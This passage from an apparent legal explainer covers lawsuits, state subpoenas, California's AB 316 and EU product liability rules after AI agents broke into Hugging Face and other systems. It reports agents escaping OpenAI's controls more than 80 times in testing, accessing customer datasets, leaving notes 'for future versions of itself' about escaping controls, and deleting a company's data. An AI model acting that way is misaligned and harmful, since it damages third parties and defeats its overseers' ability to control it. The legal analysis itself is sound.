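LASST has since joined a much broader legal challenge. On November 12, four other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face intrusion and adds incidents such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. The day after they filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

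An injured company would get little directly from either case. A ruling on when a provider "knowingly" causes an agent's break-in could help it, but a judge could dismiss LASST's case for lack of standing without reaching that question. Hugging Face and some of its customers would not face the standing problem. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets. The owners of those datasets could argue that California's anti-hacking law protects them too.

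### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, limits the defenses available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". After an agent incident, a company therefore cannot defend itself by claiming that the software made its own decision and nobody at the company is responsible.

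The law doesn't make the provider liable for everything its AI does. The claimant still has to prove every element of an ordinary claim, and a defendant may dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another person or company.

AB 316 could stop Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS from arguing that the AI acted alone if somebody sued over the PocketOS deletion. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor could not use that defense, but it could still blame PocketOS or Railway and rely on the liability cap in its contract.

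AB 316 is also less helpful for proving knowledge than LASST might hope. If OpenAI tells the court it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, that looks more like a denial of something LASST has to prove than the defense that AB 316 forbids, though LASST can argue that the two are the same. The law doesn't remove a claimant's burden of proof. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 covers harm "to the plaintiff", whereas the agents broke into Hugging Face and LASST lost only staff time.

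The law should help claimants most in negligence cases. The provider can't use the agent's independence as a defense, so the dispute is over whether a competent company would have expected the agent to misbehave and stopped it.

### What the attorneys general have demanded

Unlike injured companies, state attorneys general can demand records before filing a lawsuit and don't have to prove that they lost money.

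| Action | What it demanded | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from fifteen states, August 2026 | Preservation of every record of the breach | A formal warning. Destroying records afterwards could lead to court penalties |
| California subpoena, September 30 | More information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose | A court can order compliance |
| California lawsuit, November 16 | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | None until a court grants an order or the two sides settle |

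*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fifteen states wanted OpenAI to keep, among other things, any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, joined them. The states' notice resembles Larkfield's preservation letter, but OpenAI would be much more foolish to ignore the notice. The notice did not require OpenAI to show anyone the records.

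A larger group of 42 states was already investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Given that focus, the inquiry is unlikely to produce evidence about agents that a hacked company could use.

California went further with a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which the state Attorney General's Office describes in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* adds that reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI developers had surfaced a day earlier.

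California Attorney General Rob Bonta was not satisfied with OpenAI's answers. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the company supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state sued less than seven weeks after its September subpoena, which is a short time for a large production of documents. Still, if a state with subpoena power received so little, a small company making a voluntary request should expect difficulty getting information.

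### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the others may not have affected an outside company, which would have given OpenAI less reason to announce them. But a company with an unexplained intrusion in its logs now has a good reason to ask OpenAI in writing whether any of the undisclosed incidents involved the company's systems.

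The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Foreseeability is central to a negligence claim, so an injured company has good reason to read the state's evidence closely. But the complaint is one side's argument. For example, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring tool raised the alarm.

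Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company's experiments endanger anyone with a connected computer. A break-in at one company is an unusual basis for a nuisance claim, which usually concerns problems such as pollution or blocked roads. The state will have to persuade the judge that the danger to everybody else is real and continuing.

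OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have confirmed incidents of their own, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI withheld details from investigators.

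The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But in a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson because the courts counted each of the company's misleading communications as a violation. If a judge counted OpenAI's statements about safety the same way, the total could be far higher.

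None of the penalty money would go to Hugging Face. Restitution normally returns money that a defendant took, but OpenAI's agents took data and staff time, not money, from Hugging Face. If anyone receives restitution, OpenAI's paying customers seem like better candidates than Hugging Face.

Abatement, the remedy for a nuisance, could do more. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, and the money went to local governments to remove the danger. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly pay for cyber defences, which would come close to what Delangue requested in July. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

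An injured company can try to influence the outcome by sending Bonta's office its logs and an account of its costs, and by asking that any settlement require OpenAI to notify every affected company and give each one the relevant records. This costs little and doesn't prevent the company from suing later. If the state wins at trial, the company may be able to rely on the court's findings in its own lawsuit. A settlement would be less useful as evidence because it usually includes no admission of wrongdoing.

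### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It applies strict liability to software, including AI systems, whether downloaded or used online.

Businesses can't claim for their own losses under the Directive, because it compensates only natural persons. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and destroyed or corrupted data used for professional purposes, so a sole trader, though a natural person, could not claim for a wiped customer database. Lost profits don't count as a separate kind of damage either.

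The Directive might indirectly help a company whose agent harms its users. Suppose a photo-storage company's agent, built on a defective model, deletes users' family pictures. The users could claim against the company or the model's provider. If the company compensated them first, it might be able to take over their claims against the provider, because the Directive allows someone who has acquired an injured person's rights to sue. Much of this would depend on national law, so the company should get legal advice before paying on that assumption.

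The Directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. These rules would be very useful to a company trying to get an agent's trace, which makes the exclusion of businesses more frustrating.

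A European company seeking compensation for its own losses has to rely on its contract or national negligence law, which varies by country. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not placed the main model on the market.

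### Suing or negotiating

A claimant can compel the provider to show internal records through a process called discovery. If the company sued OpenAI, it could request the messages between OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27, the approval for restarting the tests on July 7, and any earlier warnings about the test environment. It could also question the people involved under oath. No provider has volunteered anything comparable. In California's state courts, a claimant can usually request documents ten days after serving the lawsuit, whereas in federal court it must normally wait until the two sides have agreed on a discovery plan.

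The provider gets discovery too. It will ask when the company last updated its software, who left a credential exposed and whether anyone ignored an alert. Hugging Face, for example, would have to explain the flaws in its own systems that the agents exploited. A company should learn the answers before it sues, because the provider will use any embarrassing ones to argue that the company caused part of its own loss.

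Cost rules out a lawsuit for many companies. Suppose Larkfield would spend $300,000 on a case worth $914,000. It would need about a 33% chance of complete victory to break even ($300,000 ÷ $914,000). If it expected the court to award it legal fees after a win, as California's anti-hacking law permits, it would need about a 25% chance ($300,000 ÷ $1,214,000). Those are high odds for a claim that no court has tested. The money would also arrive years later. Delta needed seven months just to get past CrowdStrike's first attempt to have its case dismissed.

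Negotiation works better than a lawsuit when the company wants logs, help from engineers or a quick payment. Hugging Face obtained joint forensic work and access to restricted models without threatening anyone. A lawsuit might have ended that cooperation, because lawyers would have insisted on approving every message between the two companies' engineers. A company with no ongoing relationship with the provider has less to lose by suing.

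The value of a first ruling is harder to estimate. If Larkfield won, every later victim could cite its case, but Larkfield alone would have paid for it. The benefit to later victims is a good reason for non-profits and states to bring test cases, but not for a small company to do so. Losing once could expose a provider to claims over many other incidents, so the provider may pay Larkfield more than the claim is worth to avoid a published decision. It would probably want confidentiality in return.

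Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled, Kovacs reported. Either side in a dispute can cite this warning when the other claims to be certain of winning, so it supports a settlement for part of the loss.

An injured company doesn't have to decide immediately whether to sue. The federal anti-hacking law generally allows two years to sue and California's allows three, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to bring a federal claim. A company can use some of that time to negotiate and to see what happens in the California cases. It should ask the provider to sign a tolling agreement, which stops the legal deadline from running while they talk. If the provider refuses, the company should have a lawyer draft the complaint well before the deadline.
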